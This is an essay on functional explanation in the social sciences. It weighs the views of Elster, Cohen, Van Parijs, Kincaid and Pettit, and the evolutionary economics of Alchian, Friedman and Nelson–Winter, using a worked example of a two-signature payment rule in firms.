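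Stinchcombe took a mixture of reasons like this as a clue. If people give "erratic and unconvincing reasons" for a structure, and it persists when those reasons don't apply, he thought one of its unrecognized consequences was the likely cause. This evidence is suggestive at best. Wright points out that a ritual might just be the combined result of fifty different motives. But he adds that if the motives keep shifting while the ritual stays the same for generations, we need something else to explain its stability.

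Even then, people may choose the wrong effect as the explanation. The two-signature rule might both stop forgeries and train future managers. Wright notes that one effect of a practice may explain it while another is an accidental benefit. We could test this by looking at firms where only one effect is possible. If firms whose bank already blocks every forgery still return to the rule whenever they run short of trained managers, training is the better candidate.

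### Selection between firms and reinforcement inside one

Of the processes on the list, closure and reward matter most for organizations. Elster likewise names selection and reinforcement as the two main ways the consequences of behaviour can make it more likely to recur (*Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection*, in *Explaining Social Behavior*). Van Parijs gives the clearest account of how the two differ.

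Natural selection and similar processes select a trait by selecting the whole entity that has it. A firm without the two-signature rule goes bankrupt, and its one-signature rule disappears with the rest of the firm. Reinforcement selects the trait directly, within an entity that survives. A firm that loses money under a one-signature rule drops the rule and keeps everything else.

Closures and rule changes can produce the same share of firms with the rule. In the earlier example, closures alone raised that share from a half to two thirds. Suppose instead that all hundred firms survive, but seventeen of the fifty without the rule adopt it after a costly fraud. Sixty-seven of the hundred then have it, which is again about two thirds. Somebody who knew only the final share could not tell these histories apart. They would also need a list of the firms that closed and a record of the firms that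 changed their rules.

Unlike selection, reinforcement can also explain a change in one particular entity. An employee who asks why *this* firm has the rule will therefore learn more from a reinforcement explanation, if one is true. But reinforcement requires somebody in the firm to notice the link between the rule and the lower losses, whereas selection through bankruptcy does not.

Van Parijs also points out that selection depends on *relative* success, while reinforcement usually depends on whether results are good enough by the entity's own standard. People who are satisfied enough keep their habits, even if better ones are available. If their satisfaction falls below some threshold, they change things more or less blindly until they are satisfied again.

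Suppose the managers of a firm tolerate up to $20,000 of fraud a year. When losses reach $35,000, they replace a clerk, then change banks, then introduce a second signature. Losses fall to $15,000, and the managers stop experimenting. Even if every competitor loses only $5,000, reinforcement gives the managers no reason to do more, because $15,000 is within their tolerance. Selection could still eliminate the firm if the extra $10,000 makes it more likely to fail than its rivals.

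Managers who always want better results may still settle on a practice that isn't the best available. Linares explains, following Van Parijs, that reinforcement works on small variations around current behaviour, so it can stop at a point where every small change makes things worse. A firm that requires a second signature on payments above $5,000 might try $4,000 and $6,000, find both worse, and return to $5,000. It would never learn from these trials that a different payment system would serve it better than any of the three thresholds.

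Reinforcement also needs enough trials. Van Parijs raises this as a problem for the Marxist claim that societies adopt whichever relations of production best develop their technology. A whole society would have to try out different relations of production. If it changed them rarely, it would have very little chance of finding the best ones, and if it changed them often, there would be no settled arrangement to explain. This dilemma doesn't arise for linguistic habits, because many individuals can experiment with them separately.

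A firm's payment rule is more like a society's relations of production than like a linguistic habit. The whole firm has one rule, managers may reconsider it only once in a decade, and a large forgery may occur only once in several years. Managers can hardly discover the best rule from so few results. Van Parijs responds to the same problem in societies by making a weaker claim. If people change their arrangements mainly when results are very bad, even a few changes will tend to move them away from the worst ones. It is then reasonable to expect that disastrous arrangements won't last long, but not that people will settle on the best one.

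### Settling without a function

Arrangements can also become common because people seldom leave them. Stinchcombe later proposed treating social change as an *absorbing process*, in which institutions keep changing until they reach a state where nothing presses them to change further. Mathematicians call this an absorbing Markov process. The probability of each move between states depends only on the current state, and a state is absorbing if the process never leaves it. Van Parijs also calls a state absorbing if the process hardly ever leaves it.

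Suppose that firms have either arrangement A, one signature, or arrangement B, two signatures. Each year a firm with A switches to B with probability 0.30, and a firm with B switches to A with probability 0.02. The shares stop changing when equal numbers of firms move in each direction. If b is the share with B, that happens when:

0.30 × (1 − b) = 0.02 × b

b = 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375

So about 94 per cent of firms end up with two signatures. If all of them start with one, about 30 per cent have two after a year, 80 per cent after five years and 92 per cent after ten. No firm has closed, and the calculation does not assume that B is any better than A.

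These numbers could have a mundane explanation. Perhaps 30 per cent of the firms that require one signature replace their accounting software each year, and the new software requires two approvals unless the firm pays a programmer to remove the second, which hardly any do. The two-signature rule would then spread through nearly the whole industry, just as quickly as if forgery had never existed.

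In a footnote to his 1982 article on Marxism and game theory, Elster allowed that Stinchcombe's proposal could serve as a basis for functional explanation. He considered it a limited one, because it explains a structure by the absence of destabilizing effects rather than the presence of useful ones. In the software example, the second signature would persist as long as it was too small a nuisance for anyone to remove.

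He also doubted that social institutions would ever catch up with their changing environment in this way. The speed of the process matters here. If we divide both probabilities by ten, to 0.03 and 0.002, the final share is still 94 per cent, but after ten years only about 26 per cent of firms have B. If the conditions that favour B last only ten years, the share will never get close to 94 per cent. Van Parijs concedes that social environments tend to change faster than natural ones. But he replies that societies under pressure also change their own practices faster, which biological systems can't do, and that the remaining difference is one of degree. This is a fair reply to a general ban on functional explanation, but anyone who relies on an absorbing process in a particular case still has to estimate how fast it runs.

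Van Parijs's main concern is that many things settle into a stable state that has no function. An irregular stone on a beach, for example, might have only one broad, flat side. Waves would seldom dislodge it from that side but would easily dislodge it from any other position, so we would usually find it lying on its flat side. That position is very nearly an absorbing state, but it does nothing for the stone, and nobody would say that the stone lies on its flat side in order to be stable.

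The queue at a ski lift is a similar example, which Linares takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Running the lift faster doesn't shorten the queue, because skiers who reach the top sooner also come back down sooner. The length of the queue depends on the number of skiers and the slope of the hill. It stays steady, like a homeostatic variable, although no structure exists to keep it steady and nobody benefits from the queue.

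Living things are a harder case. A sleeper shifts about until comfortable, a baby crawls off cold tiles and settles on a rug, and a hungry paramecium, a single-celled organism, moves at random until it bumps into food. Each ends up in a state it is unlikely to leave, and it seems right to explain its position by the benefit. Van Parijs answers that the benefit has this explanatory role because of the organism's history. The paramecium inherited its way of moving from ancestors that natural selection had favoured, and the baby may have learned from earlier discomfort to prefer the rug, whereas the stone has no history of selection or learning.

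Van Parijs found one example harder to dismiss. Marx suggested that a ruling class becomes stronger when it recruits the ablest people from the classes below it. If a society without social mobility is unstable because its rulers can't strengthen themselves this way, societies should tend to develop mobility and keep it. This can happen without competition between societies and without anyone feeling discomfort. Yet it seems natural to say that mobility persists because it strengthens the ruling class. Van Parijs wondered whether this was a genuine functional explanation or was like saying that a man's obesity has the function of preventing him from exercising, since the lack of exercise keeps him obese.

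Requiring the loop to pass through the beneficiary helps to separate these cases. The man's obesity sustains itself by preventing exercise, not by doing him good. In Marx's example, the benefit to the ruling class is part of the loop, provided that the class uses its added strength to preserve a system open to talented outsiders. If it uses that strength to shut out later outsiders, mobility still benefits the class, but the benefit doesn't explain why mobility persists.

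## Decide how much of the mechanism must be shown

A person can name a feedback mechanism without having evidence that it operates. For example, a colleague may say that firms keep the two-signature rule because managers react to fraud losses, without ever having seen the minutes of a meeting where managers discussed those losses. Philosophers disagree about whether the colleague has explained the rule, because they disagree about how much of the feedback loop a person must show before others should accept the explanation.

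Elster sorted the possible answers into four kinds of functionalism in his 1986 essay on Marxism and game theory:

- Naive functionalism treats a benefit as enough by itself.
- Another view requires general knowledge of the kind of process at work, as biologists know that natural selection shaped an organ without knowing the details.
- The philosopher G. A. Cohen's view requires a consequence law, a generalization that the trait appears whenever it would have a certain effect.
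- The most demanding view requires the full feedback loop.

Cohen (1978), in *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, defended functional explanation but rejected the naive version as firmly as Elster did. He imagines ten communities that are close to falling apart because they lack a religion. A prophet visits all ten. Only one accepts his teaching, because its members like his looks, and it survives while the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need doesn't explain why it adopted one.

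That is right about how the one community became religious. But the need for religion helps explain why every surviving community has one, since the communities without a religion fell apart. Cohen's example therefore refutes a claim about religion's origin but not one about its prevalence.

Elster rejects the appeal to a general kind of process because he thinks social environments change too fast for institutions to adapt to them. The remaining dispute is over whether a functional explanation can rest on Cohen's laws or must show the full feedback loop.

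### Explaining a trait before anyone knows the mechanism

Cohen's main example is an industry in which small workshops are replaced by large factories. Large factories make each unit more cheaply, which economists call economies of scale. If researchers find that factories grow when, and only when, growth would bring such savings, Cohen thinks they may reasonably conclude that factories grow *because* growth brings savings. They may conclude this before they know whether managers planned the growth or competition drove the workshops out of business.

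Elster writes the form of a consequence law as "If (if A, then B), then A." Let A be the two-signature rule and B be lower fraud losses. The law is then that if the rule would lower a firm's losses, the firm has the rule. The inner "if" has to describe what the rule *would* do. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and on that reading the whole formula is equivalent to A, which means only that the firm has the rule.

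Cohen has his own answer to the problem of backwards causation. On his account, a fact about the firm before it has the rule explains the rule: a second signature would stop a kind of fraud its payments are exposed to. Likewise, scale increased in Cohen's industry because the industry was already one in which larger units would be cheaper.

The words "and not otherwise" mean that evidence for the law has to include firms where the rule would do no good, and most of those firms should lack it. If every firm in a country requires two signatures, the law seems to hold without exception because all the firms that would benefit from the rule have it, but the firms with nothing to gain have it too.

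Cohen defends his standard with two comparisons. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still know that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knows no genetics but sees insect species regularly develop resistance to new pesticides will naturally conclude that they develop it because it protects them.

Both comparisons are persuasive because the evidence for them is unusually good. Anyone can strike one match and leave another unstruck beside it. Insects have developed resistance in many separate cases, each time after the pesticide arrived. Cohen concedes that historians and social scientists may never record adaptations as indisputable as the biological ones, but he adds that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand.

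Cohen does think the mechanism matters. He calls an account of how the effect leads to the trait an *elaboration*, and describes several kinds, which can combine. In a purposive elaboration, managers deliberately choose the trait for its effect. In a Darwinian one, competition favours firms that expanded for unrelated reasons, such as prestige. In a Lamarckian one, named after the French naturalist Lamarck, use itself reshapes the trait, as teeth might sharpen through chewing tough food. A second signer might also become better at spotting forgeries just by handling invoices. Cohen also mentions self-deception, in which the benefit influences people who don't fully acknowledge it.

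These elaborations could all fit the same law, but they support different forecasts. If managers enlarged their factories to save money, a state planning agency with no competitors could do the same. If managers wanted prestige, and competition favored the firms whose larger factories saved money, growth may no longer depend on savings once one firm has a monopoly. A consequence law can therefore give good reason to think an effect matters but be a poor guide to what will happen when conditions change.

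### A third factor, or a cause that gets there first

A law can hold even when people are wrong about the connection behind it. Elster shows this with an example from Veyne. Ancient rulers benefited from their subjects' resignation, but severe inequality produced that resignation.

The example satisfies a consequence law. Where inequality was severe, resignation was useful to the rulers, and it occurred. Where inequality was moderate, people did not resign themselves, but the rulers had no use for resignation because people would not have revolted anyway.

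Payment rules could follow the same pattern. Suppose an old accounting program doesn't match invoices to orders, so firms that use it are usually exposed to forgeries. The program also happens to require two signatures for every payment. A newer program matches invoices automatically and requires only one signature. Some firms with the old program are protected anyway because their bank blocks forgeries, and some with the new one are exposed because nobody has switched the matching on. The table shows how many firms have the two-signature rule in an invented industry of 200.

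| | Exposed to forgeries | Protected from forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| New program | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| All firms | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The rows above the bottom one show that exposure makes no difference among firms that use the same program, even though the bottom row on its own looks like excellent evidence that firms have the rule because it protects them.

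Elster's other objection is that even a genuine law may fail to explain a particular case because a different cause acted first, which philosophers call pre-emption. He returns to the ancient subjects and supposes, contrary to what he believes, that the rulers could persuade them to accept their position and did so whenever the subjects thought otherwise. The usefulness of resignation could then produce it. But where the subjects had already resigned themselves, the rulers had nothing to do, so the law doesn't explain their resignation even though it guarantees it.

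The founder who copied the two-signature rule is a case of pre-emption if the firm's managers would otherwise have introduced the rule after the first serious fraud. Perhaps managers in every exposed firm would do so, which would make the law true. But in this firm the founder acted first, so the managers never had occasion to. If the law is true, better statistics on other firms won't show that it is a mistake to explain this firm's rule by it, and we can find that out only from the firm's history.

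### What Elster conceded

Ordinary causal explanations face both problems too. The remedy for them is to fill in the steps between cause and effect, which leaves less room for a third factor or a rival cause. Elster used to think that a functional explanation could improve only if somebody produced the whole feedback mechanism. In the 1986 essay he called this an error, and showed why with an example based on Marx's idea about social mobility:

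1. Able people from the exploited class move up into the ruling class, and the regime prospers.
2. Prosperity gives the regime legitimacy and also creates more openings for people to move up.
3. Legitimacy leads people to want individual advancement instead of revolution.
4. Since people have both the desire and the openings, more of them move up.

A researcher might begin with only the law that mobility occurs whenever it would make the regime prosper. The researcher might then learn that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings, and that mobility occurs whenever it would bring both. This explanation is better but still functional, because the researcher doesn't know how legitimacy leads back to mobility. Adding people's desire for advancement supplies this link and makes the explanation causal. Elster therefore calls functional explanation "second-best", since improving it as far as possible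 turns it into a causal explanation.

A researcher can show more or less of a feedback loop. For the two-signature rule, one researcher might know only that exposed firms have it. Another might also know that the rule lowers losses and that managers receive the loss figures every quarter, but not know what the managers do with them.

Elster now wrote of Cohen's proposal that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". He even called the demand for the full loop excessively purist in principle, but he still thought demanding the full loop was the only viable research strategy in practice, chiefly because there are too few cases to establish the laws. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. He also thought researchers would do much better to look for a mechanism than to collect more confirming cases.

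The shortage of cases seriously weakens Cohen's main intended use of consequence laws, which was to explain a society's relations of production by what they do for its technology. Nobody can check "and not otherwise" against a single case. The objection has less force against claims about firms, because there are many firms and they differ in how much fraud they face.

Elster's advice to look for the mechanism holds even when there are many cases. Another thousand firms split between the same two accounting programs would make the false law look better supported, but someone who spent an afternoon reading the old program's manual would probably discover that it is false.

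Schwartz argues in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* that, contrary to what Elster claimed, Elster's standard is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's reliance on laws.

### Tests that stop short of the full loop

Researchers can often show more than a correlation but less than a complete feedback loop. Kincaid (1990), in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, thought that much functionalism was bad science but that "the problem is not one of principle but of practice". He set out to describe how a functional hypothesis could be confirmed.

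According to AcaWiki's summary of *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, Kincaid divides the claim into two premises: the trait has the effect, and the trait persists because of the effect. To test the second, he borrows from biology the practice of correlating traits with environments. For the two-signature rule, a researcher would check whether the rule is more common where forgers are more active, then control for other causes that might produce the same correlation, as the table does by separating the firms by accounting program.

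Researchers can control for the accounting program because it is a rival cause, but controlling for fraud losses is risky because they are a link in the proposed loop. If managers keep the rule because it lowers losses, comparing only firms with equal losses removes the difference managers respond to. A researcher who did this might find no connection and wrongly reject a true explanation.

Kincaid also describes an argument from optimality. Its premises are that a certain trait would best solve a problem in the environment, that selection would establish the best solution, and that the observed trait is the one predicted. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is often doubtful because both selection and reinforcement can stop at a merely tolerable solution.

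One successful prediction is also weak evidence. If firms chose at random among three kinds of protection, a researcher would predict the right one a third of the time. Suppose instead that the researcher predicts the common arrangement in ten industries with different problems and is right every time. If the industries settled their arrangements independently, the probability of doing that by luck is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. This would be strong evidence that the problems are related to the arrangements, although a third factor could still connect them.

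Some philosophers think functional claims have no special need for a mechanism, because they regard such claims as ordinary causal claims that researchers can test in ordinary ways. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* contains an argument that functional claims raise a special difficulty because functional explanations are connected to second-order causal claims. A first-order claim is that the rule lowers losses. A second-order claim is that *the fact that the rule lowers losses* has a further effect, such as keeping the rule in place.

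A researcher would test the second-order claim directly by comparing firms where the rule works with firms where it doesn't. But whatever makes the rule work may also keep it in place. For instance, conscientious staff read invoices before signing them, and they also follow company rules long after everyone has forgotten the reason. Their conscientiousness would then make the rule last longer in the firms where it works, even if the rule's success did nothing to preserve it.

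A known mechanism helps because it replaces one awkward claim with several ordinary ones. For example, second signers refuse forgeries, these refusals lower losses, and managers see the lower losses and keep the rule because of them. A researcher can look for a third factor at each link. Under the paper's argument, an account in terms of fraud, bankruptcies and the changing share of firms with the rule could also work, because the links need not describe interactions between individuals.

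Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, warns against requiring a mechanism for every causal claim. If the claim that the rule lowers losses needs an intermediate step, adding that step creates two new causal claims, each of which needs its own intermediate step, and so on without end. Evidence about mechanisms also can't replace evidence from correlations, because researchers use correlations to establish each link in a mechanism, even in experiments. And people can know that a ball broke a window without knowing the intermediate causes.

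Kincaid is right that the search has to stop somewhere. But the window is an easy case because hardly anything else could have broken it at that moment. A twenty-year-old payment rule could have survived for many reasons, so it is reasonable to ask for more steps until the evidence excludes the main rival explanations. If managers restored the rule the day after a forgery and wrote in the minutes that the forgery was the reason, nobody needs to know what happened in their brains. Kincaid concludes that mechanisms can be useful, essential or harmful, depending on the context and on what researchers already know.

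### Why a trait would come back

In Elster's example of pre-emption, the rulers are ready to persuade their subjects but never have to. Philip Pettit thinks such idle causes can still explain something. His paper *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) begins with the complaint that functional explanations postulate a hidden mechanism, a black box, that turns out to be empty. For example, sociologists explained religious rituals by the solidarity they promote, but in most such cases there is no evidence that selection ever took place.

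Pettit accepts this for the sake of argument. He replies that the box may contain a mechanism that has never operated but would if the ritual were in danger of disappearing. He calls this virtual selection.

He illustrates the idea with a ball that rolls in a straight line between small posts. The posts didn't set the ball rolling, and they don't keep it straight, because nothing is pushing it off course. But if something pushed it sideways, the posts would return it to its path. They therefore explain the *resilience* of its course.

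Golf clubs are his social example. Suppose they spread only because people enjoy playing golf. The clubs also help well-off members make useful business contacts, though this had nothing to do with their spread. If fees then rose sharply, members would reconsider their membership and notice the contacts, and many would keep paying. Some would leave and find that they had lost out, which would warn the rest against leaving. The contacts would explain why golf clubs can survive a rise in fees, but not why golf clubs exist.

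The same reasoning applies to the founder who copied the two-signature rule in a firm whose managers would have introduced it anyway. His copying explains why the rule is there, and the managers' readiness to introduce it explains why it would return if somebody abolished it. Elster treats such cases as an objection to one explanation, while Pettit uses them as the basis of another.

Pettit's example of harsh criminal sentences shows how detailed such a claim can be. Politicians who have read criminological research reduce the penalties for some kind of crime. Eventually somebody commits a shocking crime of that kind, the media publicize it, and the public is outraged. Politicians who want re-election have to respond in a form short enough for a headline or a television clip. The only effective response that short is to call for harsher penalties, so the penalties rise again. On this account,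 the function of harsh sentences is to placate the public, and they can do this even if they don't reduce crime.

Some functions fail this test. Sociologists have proposed that unequal rewards exist because they fill jobs that are important but unattractive. Pettit points out that if the inequality disappeared, everyone might notice the loss without any individual being able to restore the inequality. The explanation works only if some central body, such as a government, would step in. Anyone who claims that a trait is resilient should therefore be able to identify who or what would bring it back.

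He also suggests that a consequence law will hold when an effect gives resilience to whatever regularly produces it. He thinks it reasonable to guess that if a trait would survive a threat today, it survived earlier threats for the same reason, though this remains a guess until someone finds those threats in the historical record.

The best evidence that the two-signature rule is resilient comes from disturbances unrelated to its usefulness. If managers suspended the rule because they had seen that it was pointless, we would learn little about other firms from its failure to return.

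Suppose that forty firms had to suspend the rule for three months while they changed accounting programs. Twenty were exposed to forged invoices, and banks protected the other twenty from them. If sixteen of the exposed firms but only five of the protected ones later restored the rule, the rule's protection against fraud would be a good candidate to explain the difference. If sixteen in each group restored it, habit or the company handbook would be a more likely explanation for its return.

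The timing is also a clue, because managers who restore the rule after a forgery gets through are responding to what happens without it, while those who restore it on the first possible day may be acting on an untested belief.

Where there have been no disturbances, a researcher can check the parts of the standby mechanism separately, by asking whether the managers hear about fraud losses, whether they can change the payment rules, and whether they have tightened other rules after other losses. If the answer to all three is yes, a recovery is plausible, though observing one would be stronger evidence.

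Someone who can't show that forgeries bankrupted firms without the rule more often than firms with it may still argue that firms would restore the rule if it were suspended. They would then be making a claim about the rule's recovery instead of its prevalence.

### What the defender of the rule has to show

How much of the mechanism should be shown depends on the cases available and on what people will do with the answer. If there are hundreds of comparable firms, including some with no use for the rule, a well-controlled correlation can justify provisionally believing that the rule's effect helps explain how common the rule is. For a single firm, pre-emption is too likely for a correlation to be enough, so the defender needs that firm's own records. Anyone who wants to predict what will happen under new managers or weaker competition also needs to know the mechanism.

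| Position | What someone defending the rule's function must show | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Naive functionalism | The rule benefits the firm | Whether the benefit has anything to do with the rule's survival |
| General kind of mechanism | A process such as competition operates on firms and is fast enough to shape their payment rules | How it acted on this rule in particular |
| Consequence law (Cohen) | Across many firms, the rule is present where it would reduce losses and absent where it would not | How the reduction in losses leads firms to have the rule |
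| Controlled tests (Kincaid) | The rule reduces losses, and its link with exposure to fraud remains after controls for rival causes such as software | Some or all of the steps in the loop, if the evidence excludes the main rivals |
| Full loop (Elster's practical standard) | Each step from refused forgeries to the rule's survival, through closures or managers' decisions | Finer detail within each step |
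| Resilience (Pettit) | Firms restore the rule after a disturbance because of what it does about fraud, or have a working mechanism that would make them do so | Why the rule began, and why it has lasted while undisturbed |

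## Check that competition is strong and fast enough

Competition among firms is the mechanism Elster objects to least, but by 1986 he was guarded even about that. He noted that some people take the comparison with biology literally and suppose that firms evolve because some survive and others don't, and he referred readers to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for a "vigorous rebuttal". So competition can explain a trait in principle, but whether it explains the two-signature rule depends on how strongly and quickly it acts on payment rules.

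### Success without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict how an industry will change even if its managers can't. He noted that maximizing profits is difficult under uncertainty because each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. If one plan offers a higher average profit than another but also a greater risk of a large loss, it makes no sense to ask which one maximizes profit. But firms that make losses still disappear, leaving the profitable ones, whatever reasoning their managers used.

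Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling later, even though none of the travellers knows which it is. The people on that road were lucky, though we might call them wise. If the fuel supplies move to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

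In his business example, wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm in the industry uses less labour than before. The interviewer would miss this change even though every answer was true. In the same way, fraud could make the two-signature rule common even if no manager kept the rule because of fraud. In the University of Wisconsin seminar papers, Wright says selection among firms is a functional explanation because the properties that help firms survive need not be ones that anybody chose for the sake of profit.

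In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) drew the bolder conclusion that selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximize their returns. He wrote that a firm may act from habit or at random, but will prosper and gain resources to expand if it happens to behave as a well-informed maximizer of returns would. Otherwise it will lose resources, and only outside money can keep it going.

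Alchian's argument implies only that the survivors do better than their actual competitors, as Barnett and Levinthal (2017) point out in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. Alchian compares competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. A practice also can't spread unless some firm tries it. If automatic matching of invoices would protect firms better than a second signature, but no firm has tried it, competition can still spread the two-signature rule at the expense of the one-signature rule. A defender who cites competition should therefore claim only that the rule beat the alternatives firms were using, not that it is the best rule.

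### What has to be true of the firms

Organizations and Markets' *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) objects to Friedman's strong version, arguing that we know little about how this kind of competition works. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, had already examined the conditions under which selection would leave firms behaving like profit maximizers. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, later offered their simulation models of competing firms as a rival to the standard theory. For selection to work on a single trait, such as the two-signature rule, firms must differ in it and keep it, the trait must affect their survival or growth, and either the successful firms must expand or newcomers must copy them.

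The first requirement is easy to check. If a bank makes all its customers use two signatures, closures among those customers can't change the share of them that follow the rule.

The second is harder to meet. AcaWiki's *An evolutionary theory of economic change* summarizes Nelson and Winter's theory, in which a firm's routines play the part of genes. But a manager can abolish a payment rule in an afternoon, whereas an animal keeps its genes for life. If firms regularly switch between requiring one signature and two, a closure in December may have little to do with the rule the firm had in March. Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations much as biologists study populations of animals, have traditionally assumed that organizations change little once founded. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes this view, on which populations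 change mainly because some organizations open and others close. This assumption seems more plausible for a trait like a factory's location than for a payment rule.

A high failure rate is not enough to meet the third requirement. In *The Real Failure Rate of Restaurants*, Muller and Woods (1991) followed restaurants in Syracuse, New York, and in Boone and Shelby, North Carolina, for ten years each. Closures rose after the recession of the early 1980s and after local shocks such as the opening or closing of a large employer. Muller and Woods tentatively concluded that outside conditions contribute more to failure than people usually think. If the loss of a factory ruins careful and careless restaurants alike, many restaurants will close without any selection for care.

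Friedman's remark about outside money also applies to this requirement. A subsidiary may lose money to forgers every year and survive because its parent company covers the losses. Competition then puts no pressure on its payment rule until the parent stops covering them.

The last requirement matters most when few firms grow. In Friedman's argument, a successful firm uses its profits to expand, but a family firm may pay them out and never open a second branch. In that case, the rule can spread only if new firms resemble the survivors.

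### How fast closures can spread a trait

A short formula shows how far competition can spread the rule in a given time. The *odds* of having the rule are the share of firms with it divided by the share without it. If half of firms have it, the odds are 1, and if 90 per cent have it, they are 90/10, or 9.

Let s₁ be the yearly survival rate of firms with the rule and s₀ the rate of firms without it. Survival multiplies the number of firms with the rule by s₁ and the number without it by s₀, so it multiplies the odds by s₁/s₀. If new firms copy the survivors' mix, they add to both groups in proportion and leave the odds alone. After t years:

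odds after t years = starting odds × (s₁/s₀)ᵗ

Take yearly survival of 90 per cent with the rule and 88 per cent without it. The odds then grow by a factor of 0.90/0.88, or about 1.023, each year. To go from half of firms to 90 per cent, they have to grow ninefold:

t = ln 9 / ln(0.90/0.88) ≈ 2.197/0.0225 ≈ 98 years

A trait that starts out rare takes much longer to spread. At the same rates, a rule that only 1 per cent of firms have would need about 204 years just to reach half of them.

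The formula also works for growth if we measure shares of the industry's business instead of shares of its firms. If no firm closed, but firms with the rule grew by 5 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent, firms with the rule would take about 114 years to go from half of the business to 90 per cent. If they have both advantages, the two ratios multiply, and the time falls to about 53 years.

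A gap of two percentage points in yearly survival is a large effect for a payment rule. If 12 per cent of firms without the rule close each year and 10 per cent of firms with it do, the rule has to prevent one closure in six. Suppose that fraud causes only one closure in fifty among firms without the rule. Even if the rule stopped all of that fraud and cost nothing, it would raise yearly survival only from 88 per cent to 88.24 per cent. The share of firms with the rule would then take about 800 years to rise from half to 90 per cent, which is longer than any industry has had payment departments. A defender of the rule would do well to find out how many firms fraud closes before looking at survival statistics.

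The result also depends on the assumption about new firms. If each closed firm is replaced by a new one whose founder tosses a coin to choose between one signature and two, the share with the rule stops rising at about 55 per cent, because new firms without the rule then open as fast as existing firms without it close.

Luck can hide a real advantage or make one appear where there is none. If a hundred firms are split evenly, we should expect five closures a year among those with the rule and six among those without it. But chance varies these numbers so much that in nearly a third of years, more firms with the rule would close than firms without it. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which survival depends on luck alone, not skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who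 won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

### When managers adopt the rule

Firms can also adopt the rule without any of them going out of business. Suppose that closures are equally common in both groups and that 10 per cent of the firms without the rule adopt it each year. The share without it then shrinks by a tenth each year, so it falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent when 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ = 0.1, which takes about 15 years instead of 98.

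Combining adoption with closures gives a more awkward result. In the table, adoption happens after each year's closures, and new firms copy the resulting mix.

| How the rule spreads | Yearly survival with the rule | Yearly survival without it | Years from half of firms to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures only | 90% | 88% | 98 |
| Adoption only | Same in both groups | Same in both groups | 15 |
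| Adoption, and the rule helps firms survive | 90% | 88% | 13 |
| Adoption, and the rule makes firms more likely to fail | 88% | 90% | 18 |

At this rate of adoption, a rule that makes firms fail spreads almost as fast as one that helps them survive, so we can't infer from its spread through an industry in fifteen years that it helped any firm survive. Such fast spread is a reason to doubt that closures caused most of it, unless the difference in survival was very large. For closures alone to move the share that far in fifteen years, survival would have to be 90 per cent for firms with the rule and less than 78 per cent for firms without it.

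Adoption depends on what managers believe about the rule. If they adopt it because a consultant told them it prevents fraud, their belief explains its spread, even if the consultant was wrong. If they adopt it after their own losses and keep it because losses fall, the mechanism is reinforcement. Either explanation may be correct, but both differ from the claim that firms with the rule outlasted the rest.

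Copying successful firms lies somewhere in between. Alchian thought uncertainty gave managers good reason to copy whatever successful firms had in common, and he described conventional markups and orthodox accounting ratios as codified imitations of observed success. Here competition does contribute something, since it determines which firms are around to copy. But managers who copy a successful firm can't easily tell which of its habits made it successful. They may copy the second signature from a firm that prospered because of its location. (Alchian adds that bad copies are sometimes improvements, so that people can innovate by accident while trying to imitate.)

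To argue that competition explains the copying, a defender would have to show that managers copy firms with better results and that the rule contributed to those results. It would also help to know whether managers stop copying the rule where it doesn't work.

### A moving target

Even a process that favours the rule may not have time to make it common. Elster thinks social environments change too fast for institutions to keep up. He adds that a process without intentions can't aim ahead, as a hunter does when shooting at a flying bird. Selection can only favour what works under present conditions.

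The two-signature rule shows how serious this is. Suppose forgers send false invoices for twenty years, which gives firms with the rule their two-point advantage. Then the forgers turn to a fraud that a second signature doesn't stop, delays become more expensive, and firms *without* the rule have the same advantage for the next twenty years. Closures raise the share of firms with the rule from 50 per cent to 61 per cent in the first period and bring it back to 50 per cent in the second. If conditions keep alternating, the rule never becomes much more common than the alternative.

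The rule's effect on survival caused the rise from 50 to 61 per cent, so selection explains something here, and Elster's argument allows for that. But his argument shows that we can't assume competition has had time to fit a trait to present conditions just because the trait is common. At the end of the second twenty years, half of firms would still have a rule that had been hurting them for two decades.

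Van Parijs replied that societies under pressure also change their practices faster. If 2 per cent of the remaining one-signature firms adopt the second signature each year in quiet times, the rule takes about 80 years to spread from half of firms to 90 per cent. If heavy fraud raises the rate to 10 per cent, it takes about 15 years.

Faster change also helps firms drop a rule that has stopped working. If managers adopt the rule at 10 per cent a year while it helps, its share reaches 94 per cent after twenty years. If they then drop it at 10 per cent a year once it starts to hurt, the share falls below half within six years.

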